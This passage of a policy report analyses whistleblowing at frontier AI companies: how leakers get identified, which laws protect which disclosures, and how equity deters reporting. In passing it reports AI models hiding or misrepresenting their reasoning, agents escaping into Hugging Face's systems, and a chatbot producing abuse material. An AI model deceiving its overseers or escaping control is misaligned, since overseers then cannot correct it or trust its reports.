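A whistleblower is also easier to identify when few people know the disclosed fact. The employer will look for the source among the people who had access to it, who form the suspect pool. If 25 people had access and the employer knows nothing else about them, it would put the chance that any one of them is the source at 4 per cent.

Employers usually know more than that. Suppose that three of the 25 have openly criticised the company's safety decisions, and that managers consider each of them five times as likely to be the source as anyone else. If each of the three has a weight of 5 and each of the other 22 a weight of 1, the total is 37. Managers would then put the probability that a given critic is the source at 5/37, or about 14 per cent, and the probability for each of the others at 1/37, or about 3 per cent. If the managers' weights are right, one of the other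 22 is the source 59 per cent of the time, so the critics will often be suspected of something they did not do. An employee who thinks she may one day need to report something therefore has a reason to keep her criticism to herself.

Legal anonymity offers little protection when few people know about a problem. A law can require a regulator to keep a whistleblower's name secret, but a manager can still work out who knew what the regulator is asking about. Most of the federal employees who spoke up in 2010 were not identified, but much of what they had seen was waste that many colleagues could have noticed. Only 13 per cent of the famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity, so their cases offer little evidence on how well it works. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in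 the autumn of 2026 over a disputed charge of mishandling information, and two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face hack.

Electronic records can shrink the pool of possible sources further. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI's security team reportedly responds when a news story reveals internal matters. The team gives the article to a version of ChatGPT that can search company documents, Slack messages and emails. ChatGPT then lists the files and channels that contain the information and who had access to them. The report relies on one person familiar with the matter, and it's unclear whether the system has caught anyone. It would have many Slack messages to search. According to Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, former employees said that everyone at OpenAI, which then had 3,000 staff, constantly used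 Slack to discuss work. AIWI advises people to answer its survey on a personal device and a private network.

If records show that only 8 of the 25 people opened the relevant file, and two of them are dissenters, each dissenter's share of the suspicion rises from 14 to 31 per cent. If only five opened it and one is a dissenter, that person's share is 56 per cent. In the second case, the employer would have a prime suspect without direct evidence of who made the disclosure.

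A confidential report to a regulator is safer than a press story because the employer has no published text to search for clues to the source. The protection weakens once the regulator acts, since an investigator who wants a particular test result has to ask for it, and the request can show the employer what was reported. The source is harder to identify when hundreds of people know the reported fact. If 2,000 people had access to it, with the same proportion of dissenters and the same weights, each dissenter would account for about 0.2 per cent of the suspicion.

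### The insiders who talk anyway

Journalists often quote AI employees, which may make these limits seem unimportant. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that some advanced models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

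Mills's sources described a widely shared worry, without the documents or test results a regulator would need to check it. Thousands of people work at the two companies and many know about these debates, so a source has little reason to fear that the article will identify her. A source who disclosed a specific result from a dangerous-capability test would have more reason to fear being identified, because only a few people may have seen it.

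Even the number of sources is small relative to the workforce. Anthropic and OpenAI together employed about 9,300 people in the autumn of 2026, so 25 sources would be 0.27 per cent of staff, even if all were current employees. If 25 people knew a closely held fact and each had a 0.27 per cent chance of talking, the chance that at least one would talk is about 6.5 per cent. The true chance is probably higher, since Mills cannot have reached everyone who was willing to talk. But her article shows how a company can keep a particular fact secret even when dozens of its employees talk to reporters.

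The DseWiki incident fits this pattern. OpenAI kept it from the public until outsiders published their findings. Reuters also reported on the dispute inside the company, presumably with help from people who knew of it. Insiders may be more willing to talk after outsiders discover something, because the fact is no longer secret and many more people could be discussing it.

People are less likely to report a problem when others could report it. This effect also applies at frontier AI companies, but its size differs. It probably matters less for external reports, because so few people would make one even if they alone knew of the hazard. The federal finding that most people who speak up remain unidentified is unlikely to apply to facts that only a few employees know, though it may apply to matters that hundreds know. No one has tested whether the expertise of small AI teams makes up for their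 size.

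## What AI employees can lawfully report

Before reporting a hazard, an employee must judge that it is the sort of thing people report (the term j in the reporting chain), and the law influences that judgement. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken a law, but many of the dangers that worry AI employees don't involve breaking any law.

### An invoice and a test result

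Suppose an accounts clerk finds an invoice for consulting work that nobody did. She can check it against the contract, she knows that false invoicing is illegal, and she knows who lost the money. Almost anyone she shows it to will agree with her.

Suppose a tester at an AI company compares an unreleased model with its predecessor on one difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. The old model gives useful help in 2 of 50 attempts and the new one in 6 of 50, so the tester concludes that the new model is more dangerous. A colleague replies that if the models were equally capable and eight attempts succeeded in total, the new model would still have six or more of the successes about 13 per cent of the time. More attempts could settle that argument. The two might still disagree about whether help with one step matters when the others remain hard, or whether the company's filters would catch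 such requests, and the company may break no law by releasing the model anyway.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose 40 people see the test result. Eighty per cent of them think the difference is real, half of those think it makes serious harm more likely, and half of those think the safeguards are inadequate, which leaves 8 people who judge the matter reportable. Another 40 people see the invoice, and 36 of them judge it reportable. If both groups are equally willing to report what they judge reportable, and do so at the surveys' internal reporting rates of 33 to 64 per cent, the invoice produces about 12 to 23 internal reports and the test result about 3 to 5.

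In Miceli and Near's survey, reporting was more common when the wrongdoing was serious and when the evidence was convincing. Serious frauds usually leave convincing evidence, since a large theft tends to leave more records than a small one. But an AI hazard could cause enormous harm even when the only evidence of it is an ambiguous test result, and there may be no convincing proof until the harm occurs.

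### California

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in the United States, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but none for AI. State laws provide some protection, and California's matter most because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters there.

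Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of a law or regulation. They may report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The section does not protect an employee who reports a dangerous model that the company released lawfully.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, partly closes that gap. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower section covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. These employees may report two things:

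- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk
- a violation of SB 53's own rules on transparency.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

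The definition sets a minimum size for the incident but no minimum probability. A tester who sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will help to kill 10,000 people has to guess whether a court would call that risk "material". Other harms fall outside the definition however likely they are. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions chatbots that encourage users' delusions and contribute to mental health crises. Hundreds of separate crises would not count as one incident with more than 50 victims. LawAI gives the example of a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, which are not among the listed weapons.

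The right to report violations may be more useful to employees, because SB 53 created new legal duties for developers. They must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Some of these duties apply only to large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, so a large developer that secretly skips a promised test breaks state law, and an employee who reveals it is in much the same position as the clerk with the invoice.

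Some incidents are less clear, such as the DseWiki incident, which OpenAI kept to itself. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But if nobody has been hurt, an incident roughly qualifies only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An employee who objected to the company's silence could not have been sure that it was illegal.

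SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a manager, or to another covered employee with the power to investigate. The law does not list journalists or outside assessors, such as those who now work inside OpenAI. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for an injunction and recover legal fees. If she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

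Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses. It must also give all employees written notice of their rights each year. This notice could raise j, since many employees may not know that breaking a published framework is now illegal.

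A large developer that breaks the transparency rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can pursue. The maximum is well under half of what OpenAI's British subsidiary spent per employee in 2025. The penalty covers failures such as not reporting an incident, but not retaliation. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish anonymised totals each year of the reports covered employees have made. This will give forecasters an official count, though it will leave out most internal reports and anything that staff not covered by the law send to other agencies.

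Late amendments to the bill made fewer people eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. LawAI praised an earlier draft for covering contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, none of whom the final law protects. One change broadened protection by lowering the threshold, which the draft had set at 100 deaths or serious injuries.

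If 10 of the 40 people who see a dangerous test result work on risk, SB 53 protects those 10 when they report the danger. The other 30 can rely on Section 1102.5 only if they reasonably believe the company has broken a law. A software engineer who notices something wrong with a model she is training may well be among those 30.

### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deals mainly with companies' safety plans and incident reports. Employees there depend for protection on Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, whose current form dates from 2022. It covers employees, former employees and independent contractors in every industry. They may report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", either to a supervisor or to a public body such as a regulator, a court or a legislature. They must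 normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, including for emergencies. Courts can order reinstatement, back pay and, for wilful retaliation, punitive damages.

Sayidali and colleagues write that states protect only reports of illegality, with New York as the exception. Illinois appears to be another exception, since its general whistleblower law, as quoted by LawAI, protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. An employee in Chicago or New York can therefore report a dangerous but lawful release with more confidence than one in San Francisco, where far more frontier AI employees work.

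### Securities law and the stock market

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies with publicly traded shares, and employees of those companies' subsidiaries and contractors. They may report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, to a federal agency, a member of Congress, or a supervisor. Employees have only 180 days to file a retaliation complaint, and those who win can get their job back, with back pay and compensation. No agreement can waive these rights.

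Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 brought its employees under the Act, which already protected Google's and Meta's American employees. The Act does not protect OpenAI's employees because the company is still private. Anthropic's listing also widened what its staff can report. A public company describes its business and risks in a prospectus and later filings. If it misleads investors about its safety practices, and the truth would have mattered to them, an employee can report a safety failure as securities fraud.

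The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, since they too can defraud investors. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects only people who report a possible securities violation to the SEC. It offers them double back pay. LawAI recounts that lawyers for employees of OpenAI, a private company, wrote to the SEC in 2024 arguing that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke the commission's rules against silencing whistleblowers. Securities law let the employees challenge the agreements but gave them no way to complain that a model was dangerous.

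### Europe

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The Directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, former staff and job applicants. They may report through an internal channel or directly to a public authority. They may also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. An employer that harms a whistleblower must prove it had another reason for doing so, and a contract cannot waive the Directive's protection.

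The Directive protects reports of breaches, including acts that defeat the purpose of the rules, so reporting a danger is not enough for protection. But the AI Act makes more dangers illegal than American law does. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and protect the models adequately against theft. A release that is lawful in California could therefore be a breach in Europe. The Directive works through national law, so it helps staff in Paris or Dublin much more than those in San Francisco. An American employee could send information to the European Commission but would probably find it hard to enforce the Directive against an American employer.

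British law matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and OpenAI has an office there. Since 1999 the Employment Rights Act has protected workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows, among other things, that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. The danger need not involve illegality. Workers can tell their employer or an official regulator, but can go to the press only under stricter conditions. A tribunal can award unlimited compensation for dismissal, and the Act voids any contract term that prevents a protected disclosure.

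### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect two kinds of reports by current and former employees and independent contractors.

An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who reports a danger must reasonably believe that the company is failing to respond to it appropriately, so a report about a danger that the company is already working hard to fix might not qualify. A breach of California's SB 53 alone would not qualify, because it is not a breach of federal law.

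An "AI security vulnerability" is any security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An employee reporting one does not have to show that anyone has stolen anything, that a theft would endanger anyone, or that the company has broken a law.

Under the bill, people could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, a supervisor, or anyone working for the employer whom they reasonably believe can investigate. This last group might include an outside assessor the company has brought in, though a court would have to decide. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay, and compensation including legal fees. The bill would also void any contract that waived these rights or forced the employee into arbitration first.

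Under the bill, a whistleblower could sue only after complaining to the Department of Labor and waiting 180 days without a final decision. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from the aviation law AIR21, which allows 90 days to file, so an employee who waited a year to complain would probably be too late. The six-year limit on claims that Legal 500 reports applies to lawsuits.

The bill has support but has not advanced. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill in a 50–46 vote on 14 July, and the Senate had still not begun debating it by early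 November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill did not pass, and Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November. Its failure is weak evidence of broad opposition, because many other bills, including one on children's safety online, failed in the same way in the Senate's last week before the election recess (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026).

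As of December 2026, the protection is still a proposal. The House version had not reached a markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027. Its best remaining chance this year is inclusion in the final defence bill. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

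Congress could also narrow what employees can lawfully report. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House plan to set national rules for frontier AI and replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Employees can now report a company's failure to follow its framework as a violation of SB 53, but they would lose that basis for reporting if the plan removed the duty to follow the framework. One of the plan's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal rules.

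### Three disclosures compared

Three hypothetical cases show how much what an employee can lawfully report depends on where she works and what she saw. In the first, a company publishes a safety framework, skips one of the tests it promised and hides the fact. In the second, a company breaks no rule but releases a model that some of its testers consider dangerous. In the third, a company poorly protects its model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model.

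| Law | Hidden breach of a published framework | Lawful but risky release | Weak protection of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California risk staff) | Yes | Only for a catastrophic risk | If it breaks the framework or creates a catastrophic risk |
| Section 1102.5 (all California employees) | Yes, because SB 53 forbids it | No | Only if it breaks a law |
| General laws of New York and Illinois | If it breaks a law or creates a specific danger | Yes, for a substantial and specific danger | If it breaks a law or creates a specific danger |
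| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | If it misleads investors | No | If it misleads investors |
| EU Directive with Article 87 | If it also breaks the AI Act | Only if it defeats the AI Act's purpose | Probably, for the most capable models |
| UK Employment Rights Act | If it breaks a legal duty or endangers someone | Yes, if it is likely to endanger someone | If it breaks a legal duty or endangers someone |
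| S. 1792 (not in force) | If it breaks federal law or leaves a danger unaddressed | Yes, if the company responds badly to a specific danger | Yes, for state-of-the-art models |

A California employee's legal position is strongest when she reports the hidden breach, because the published framework sets out what the company should have done. Her position is much weaker for the risky release, where she has clear statutory protection only if she works on risk and reasonably believes that the danger is catastrophic. S. 1792 would help her most in reporting the risky release and the weak security.

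SB 53 already partly covers weak security, because a large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights. If that description is vague, the company's security staff could have little to report under the law.

### How broad the law should be

LawAI argues for the "substantial and specific danger" standard because a narrow law leaves out serious risks that nobody listed in advance. It also wants the law to cover outside evaluators, who are well placed to discover new dangers. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. They give the example of OpenAI's agents escaping into Hugging Face's systems, where an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned the government could not have known whether the law protected her.

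Employers reasonably worry about trade secrets, the valuable information that a company takes care to keep confidential. LawAI accepts that if a law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's employee to hand over the rival's methods. Publicly disclosing how a model helps to make weapons could also assist the people the warning was meant to stop. Where secrecy matters, LawAI proposes protecting only reports to a secure government office. S. 1792 partly does this by protecting reports to officials and people within the company but not to the press.

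Trade secret law could also deter reports of dangers that break no law. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A tester who sends the government confidential results about a lawful release may not qualify. S. 1792 protects a "lawful act" of disclosure, so an employer could argue that the bill does not protect the tester, because disclosing a trade secret without immunity is unlawful. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to reports of dangers.

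The other worry is that a broad standard would bring in more unfounded reports. It probably would, since testers often disagree about what a result means. But most of these laws require a reasonable belief, and under the federal standard the danger must be specific. The experience of federal employees also gives little reason to expect a large number of reports. They have long had the broader standard, yet few of those who saw wrongdoing in 2010 reported it outside their agency. Frontier AI employees might report more often, because more of them think their employer's product could be dangerous to the public. Whether legal protection changes behaviour at all depends largely on what happens to people who report.

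Findings from fraud are a fair guide to how readily AI employees will recognise a concealed breach of a published framework, at least where SB 53 applies, because employees can compare what the company did with what it had to do. The rate of recognition will differ, since fewer people know what a framework requires than know that false invoices are illegal. The findings are unlikely to apply to a lawful but risky release, where employees must judge a disputed probability and often do not know whether the law covers them. More serious wrongdoing and stronger proof should make AI employees more likely to report, as in fraud, but nobody has tested how they behave when the possible harm is very large and the proof is weak.

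## Equity and the price of speaking

An employee with a clear legal right to report a danger may still keep quiet because of her shares. If her report becomes public and investors take it seriously, it may lower the value of the company and of her shares, even if nobody learns who reported. If the company identifies and dismisses her, she normally loses her unvested shares. Some contracts have let a company cancel vested shares as well.

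### What employees hold

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Fortune (2026). Dagens PS calculates an average of about £1.5 million for the London staff. At $1.5 million a year, an employee with two years of vesting left could lose roughly $3 million if the company dismisses her.

The sums at Anthropic are larger because its share price has risen so fast. When the company listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards (Cameron 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* (International Business Times Australia) puts their combined value at about $232 billion, or $44 million per worker.

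Most employees hold much less than that average. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 staff hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. If that is right, the median holding is close to $10 million. The research firm Sacra estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have even $1 million in vested equity. Both firms used models because Anthropic's filing does not disclose individual holdings.

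Paper gains on Anthropic's unvested employee options came to $46 billion on 30 September, or about $8.7 million per employee. New staff depend most on future vesting. Many technology companies use a one-year "cliff", under which a quarter of an award vests after 12 months and nothing vests before then, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 per cent in the year to September, according to IBTimes UK, so at least 63 per cent of its staff had been there for less than a year. If Anthropic uses such a cliff, most of its employees had not yet earned any of their shares.

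Anthropic employees sold about $4.66 billion of shares in April 2026, at $25.91 a share. OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion more in August 2026, when the sale valued the company at $852 billion, as 李 reports in *IPO前再套现*.

A fall in the share price would affect everyone who still holds shares. Suppose a report about a hidden hazard lowers Anthropic's price by 2 per cent. An employee with $10 million in shares loses $200,000, and the staff as a whole lose about $4.6 billion, which gives her colleagues a reason to resent the report. But she might barely notice a loss of that size, since the shares closed 13 per cent below their opening price on the day of the listing, during a broad market sell-off. Dismissal probably deters people more, because it can cost one person far more and she can foresee it.

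She also can't simply sell her shares before she reports. Anthropic's prospectus lets insiders sell their shares only in stages, which continue after the company's second-quarter results for fiscal 2027, according to The Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Insider-trading law also forbids selling shares in a public company based on undisclosed information that would matter to investors. An employee who discovers a serious hidden hazard may therefore have to keep her shares until the public knows about it.

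### Stock options at companies that misreported

The most direct evidence that equity keeps employees quiet comes from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options granted to employees below the top executives. It compares 663 companies that faced shareholder lawsuits for financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011 with a control group. An option pays out only if the share price rises above the exercise price. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so employees with options gain while it continues and lose when someone exposes it.

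Companies granted more options to rank-and-file employees while they were misreporting than they did in other years, and more than the control group did. Fortune (2017) puts the increase at 14 per cent. These grants averaged 2.49 per cent of all the company's shares during the misreporting, compared with 1.62 per cent in the control group. Among misreporting companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

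This pattern fits the theory that managers use options to buy silence, but other explanations fit it too. A company whose share price is rising fast can use options to recruit cheaply, and its managers have a strong reason to inflate profits to keep the price rising. Such a company would grant more options and misreport more even if options never silenced anyone. In a published reply, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects.

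The link between options and whistleblowing allegations is also hard to interpret. A company may avoid allegations because its employees know about the fraud and say nothing, or because it hides the fraud so well that few employees know. Call and colleagues observed allegations but not how many employees knew. Their sample also leaves out companies that silenced everyone and never faced a lawsuit, so their results could understate the effect of options. A stronger test would compare employees of the same company who saw the same misconduct but held different amounts of stock.

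A later study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), suggests that equity could also help to prevent misreporting, because monitors pay more attention to the quality of financial reports when ordinary employees receive large grants. This benefit applies mainly to financial reporting, since an auditor who examines a company's revenue more carefully is unlikely to notice that its researchers skipped a test for dangerous capabilities.

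*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents the argument that shareholders benefit in the long run when a company stops abuses before they grow. An AI employee whose shares vest over three years would lose money if a hidden fault caused a disaster in that time. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would halve the share price, her expected loss is 5 per cent of her holding. Fixing the fault internally would remove that risk without alarming investors. Equity therefore probably discourages external reports much more than internal ones, and may even encourage internal reports when the employee trusts her managers to fix the problem.

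### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees lose their unvested shares when they resign, so those shares give a company little power over them afterward. Until May 2024, OpenAI kept power over former employees by threatening their vested equity. Departing staff risked losing it if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which they also had to keep secret.

Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of vested shares by refusing to sign. AIWI adds that the shares made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth, so losing them would have left the family with about $350,000. He first described his decision publicly on LessWrong, an online forum.

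The press reported on the exit papers in May. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in the documents. The company promised not to cancel vested equity and said it would release former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where those agreements were mutual.

According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, and only five had publicly confirmed their release. Others may have been released without announcing it. Even if OpenAI never cancelled any vested shares, the threat of cancellation may have kept hundreds of people quiet. We can't tell how many of them had anything to disclose, and some probably signed readily because they never intended to criticise the company.

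Kokotajlo put nearly all of his wealth at risk to speak freely, but his case is weak evidence of how common this is. If 500 people signed and he alone refused, the refusal rate was about 0.2 per cent; if ten others also refused without telling anyone, it was about 2 per cent.

In July 2024, lawyers for OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. If so, the agreements made speaking riskier for employees and removed a payment that could have compensated them for the risk.

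### The expected cost of one report

Suppose an employee has $3 million in unvested shares. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the company will identify her if she makes an external report and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance that it will dismiss her.

**expected loss = $3 million × 0.4 × 0.6 = $0.72 million**

The two probabilities are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If 2,000 people know the reported fact and her chance of identification is only 5 per cent, her expected loss falls to $90,000. The calculation leaves out lost salary and legal costs, which would raise her expected loss, and any shares a new employer might give her, which would lower it.

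An employee who has already sold shares faces the same expected loss in dollars but can bear it more easily. Economists often model this by assuming that people care about proportional changes in wealth, so that losing half of $1 million hurts as much as losing half of $10 million. With that assumption, we can calculate the most each employee would pay to remove the risk. The table compares three employees who each face a 24 per cent chance of dismissal.

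| Employee | Secure wealth | Unvested shares | Expected loss | Would pay to remove the risk | Payment as a share of total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has sold no shares | $0.5 million | $3 million | $0.72 million | $1.31 million | 37% |
| Has sold many shares | $10 million | $3 million | $0.72 million | $0.79 million | 6% |
| Joined Anthropic in 2024 | $33 million | $33 million | $7.92 million | $10.1 million | 15% |

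Wealth from earlier sales lowers the price of speaking by about 40 per cent in this example, and makes it a much smaller part of what the employee owns. But employees who are already rich often have more shares still to vest. The last row uses Weinberg's estimate, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have, on average, about $66 million of stock once it vests. Halfway through the vesting period, she would still have $33 million to lose. The table treats her vested half as secure, although its value could also fall.

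Employees who plan to give shares to charity may lose even more by speaking out. Anthropic employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Suppose one of them has $3 million still to vest, intends to pledge half of it, and can still get the match on shares that vest later. Her dismissal would cost her $1.5 million and her chosen charities $6 million. If she values a dollar for the charities as much as a dollar for herself, her expected loss is $1.8 million instead of $0.72 million.

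### What a reward would have to be worth

American securities law offers whistleblowers money as well as protection. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, pay 10 to 30 per cent of the sanction that results from a tip. Beri and Baker report that the SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, and they recommend that an AI whistleblowing programme pay a similar percentage.

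California's SB 53 pays no awards. An award of 10 to 30 per cent of its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be $100,000 to $300,000. Even if it were certain, it would cover only 14 to 42 per cent of the $0.72 million expected loss. With a 1 in 4 chance that the state wins the maximum penalty, the expected award would be $25,000 to $75,000. A copy of the SEC's programme would pay nothing for a single violation, because the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

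For a guaranteed award to match the expected loss, the penalty would have to be $2.4 million if the whistleblower received 30 per cent of it, or $7.2 million if she received 10 per cent. If she had only a 1 in 4 chance of receiving an award, the penalty would have to be four times as large, between $9.6 million and $28.8 million. A legislature that wanted rewards to work for AI employees would therefore need much larger penalties than California's, or a fund that pays awards regardless of the size of the penalty.

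Lowering the chance of identification could be cheaper. At a 5 per cent chance of identification, the expected loss is $90,000, which is less than the smallest certain award in the California example.

Rewards might matter more where an AI company has deceived investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing, and a court could impose a large penalty if the company had misled the buyers. If the penalty were $100 million, the whistleblower's award would be $10 million to $30 million. A 1 in 4 chance of $10 million is worth $2.5 million. That is more than three times the expected loss of the employee with $3 million unvested, but much less than the $7.9 million at stake for the employee who joined in 2024. This calculation assumes that rewards do not weaken moral motives.

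### Whether wealth frees people to speak

Some employees may be rich enough not to care about the money they could lose by reporting, and people who don't need their jobs have less reason to fear losing them. Sherwood News asked in 2024 why OpenAI's staff would stay once they were rich and could find work or funding anywhere. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether the company's new millionaires would leave.

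So far, the evidence on leaving points the other way. According to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026), Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that few people had left Anthropic and that its rapid rise had kept them there, because they knew what leaving would cost. Benson, who runs a marketplace for such shares, was giving his impression rather than citing data. His remark also concerns the years before the listing, when staff could rarely sell.

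A few people have risked or given up money to leave or speak. Kokotajlo put vested shares at risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). According to an NDTV report that month, he left before his equity had vested. Neither man is therefore an example of someone who got rich from share sales and then felt free to report, and no public case clearly fits that description.

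The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 offers a little more evidence. Of its 13 signatories, seven gave their names, and six of those were former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The only current employee among them, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company's shares trade publicly. Nobody who still worked at OpenAI, where shares were hard to sell, signed by name. We would expect this if equity deters people from speaking, but current employees also had to worry about their jobs and confidentiality agreements.

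Employees with little equity may speak more readily. AIWI lists 16 anonymous disclosures by insiders at AI and technology companies between March 2025 and February 2026. In one, more than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI, who label and check examples for its models, said its chatbot Grok had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. Annotation workers probably hold far less stock than researchers. But they also saw the material directly, easily recognised it as wrong and worked in a large group, so we can't conclude that they spoke only because they had little equity.

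The strongest reason to expect wealthy employees to speak is that they can afford to resign. Employees lose their unvested shares when they resign, so a later report cannot cost them those shares. Wealth may therefore produce more reports from former employees than from current ones, provided that exit agreements do not threaten their vested shares. Those reports would come later and rely on older information. Anthropic's staff will be able to sell more of their shares in stages during 2027, which offers a natural test. If wealth frees people to speak, external reports by current and former staff should become more common as they sell, even if the number of hazards stays the same.

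Anthropic and OpenAI employees sold billions of dollars of stock in 2025 and 2026 without any visible rise in reports by named people. For now, a forecaster should assume that equity makes current staff less likely overall to report externally, and that the effect is smaller for those who have already sold a lot of it.

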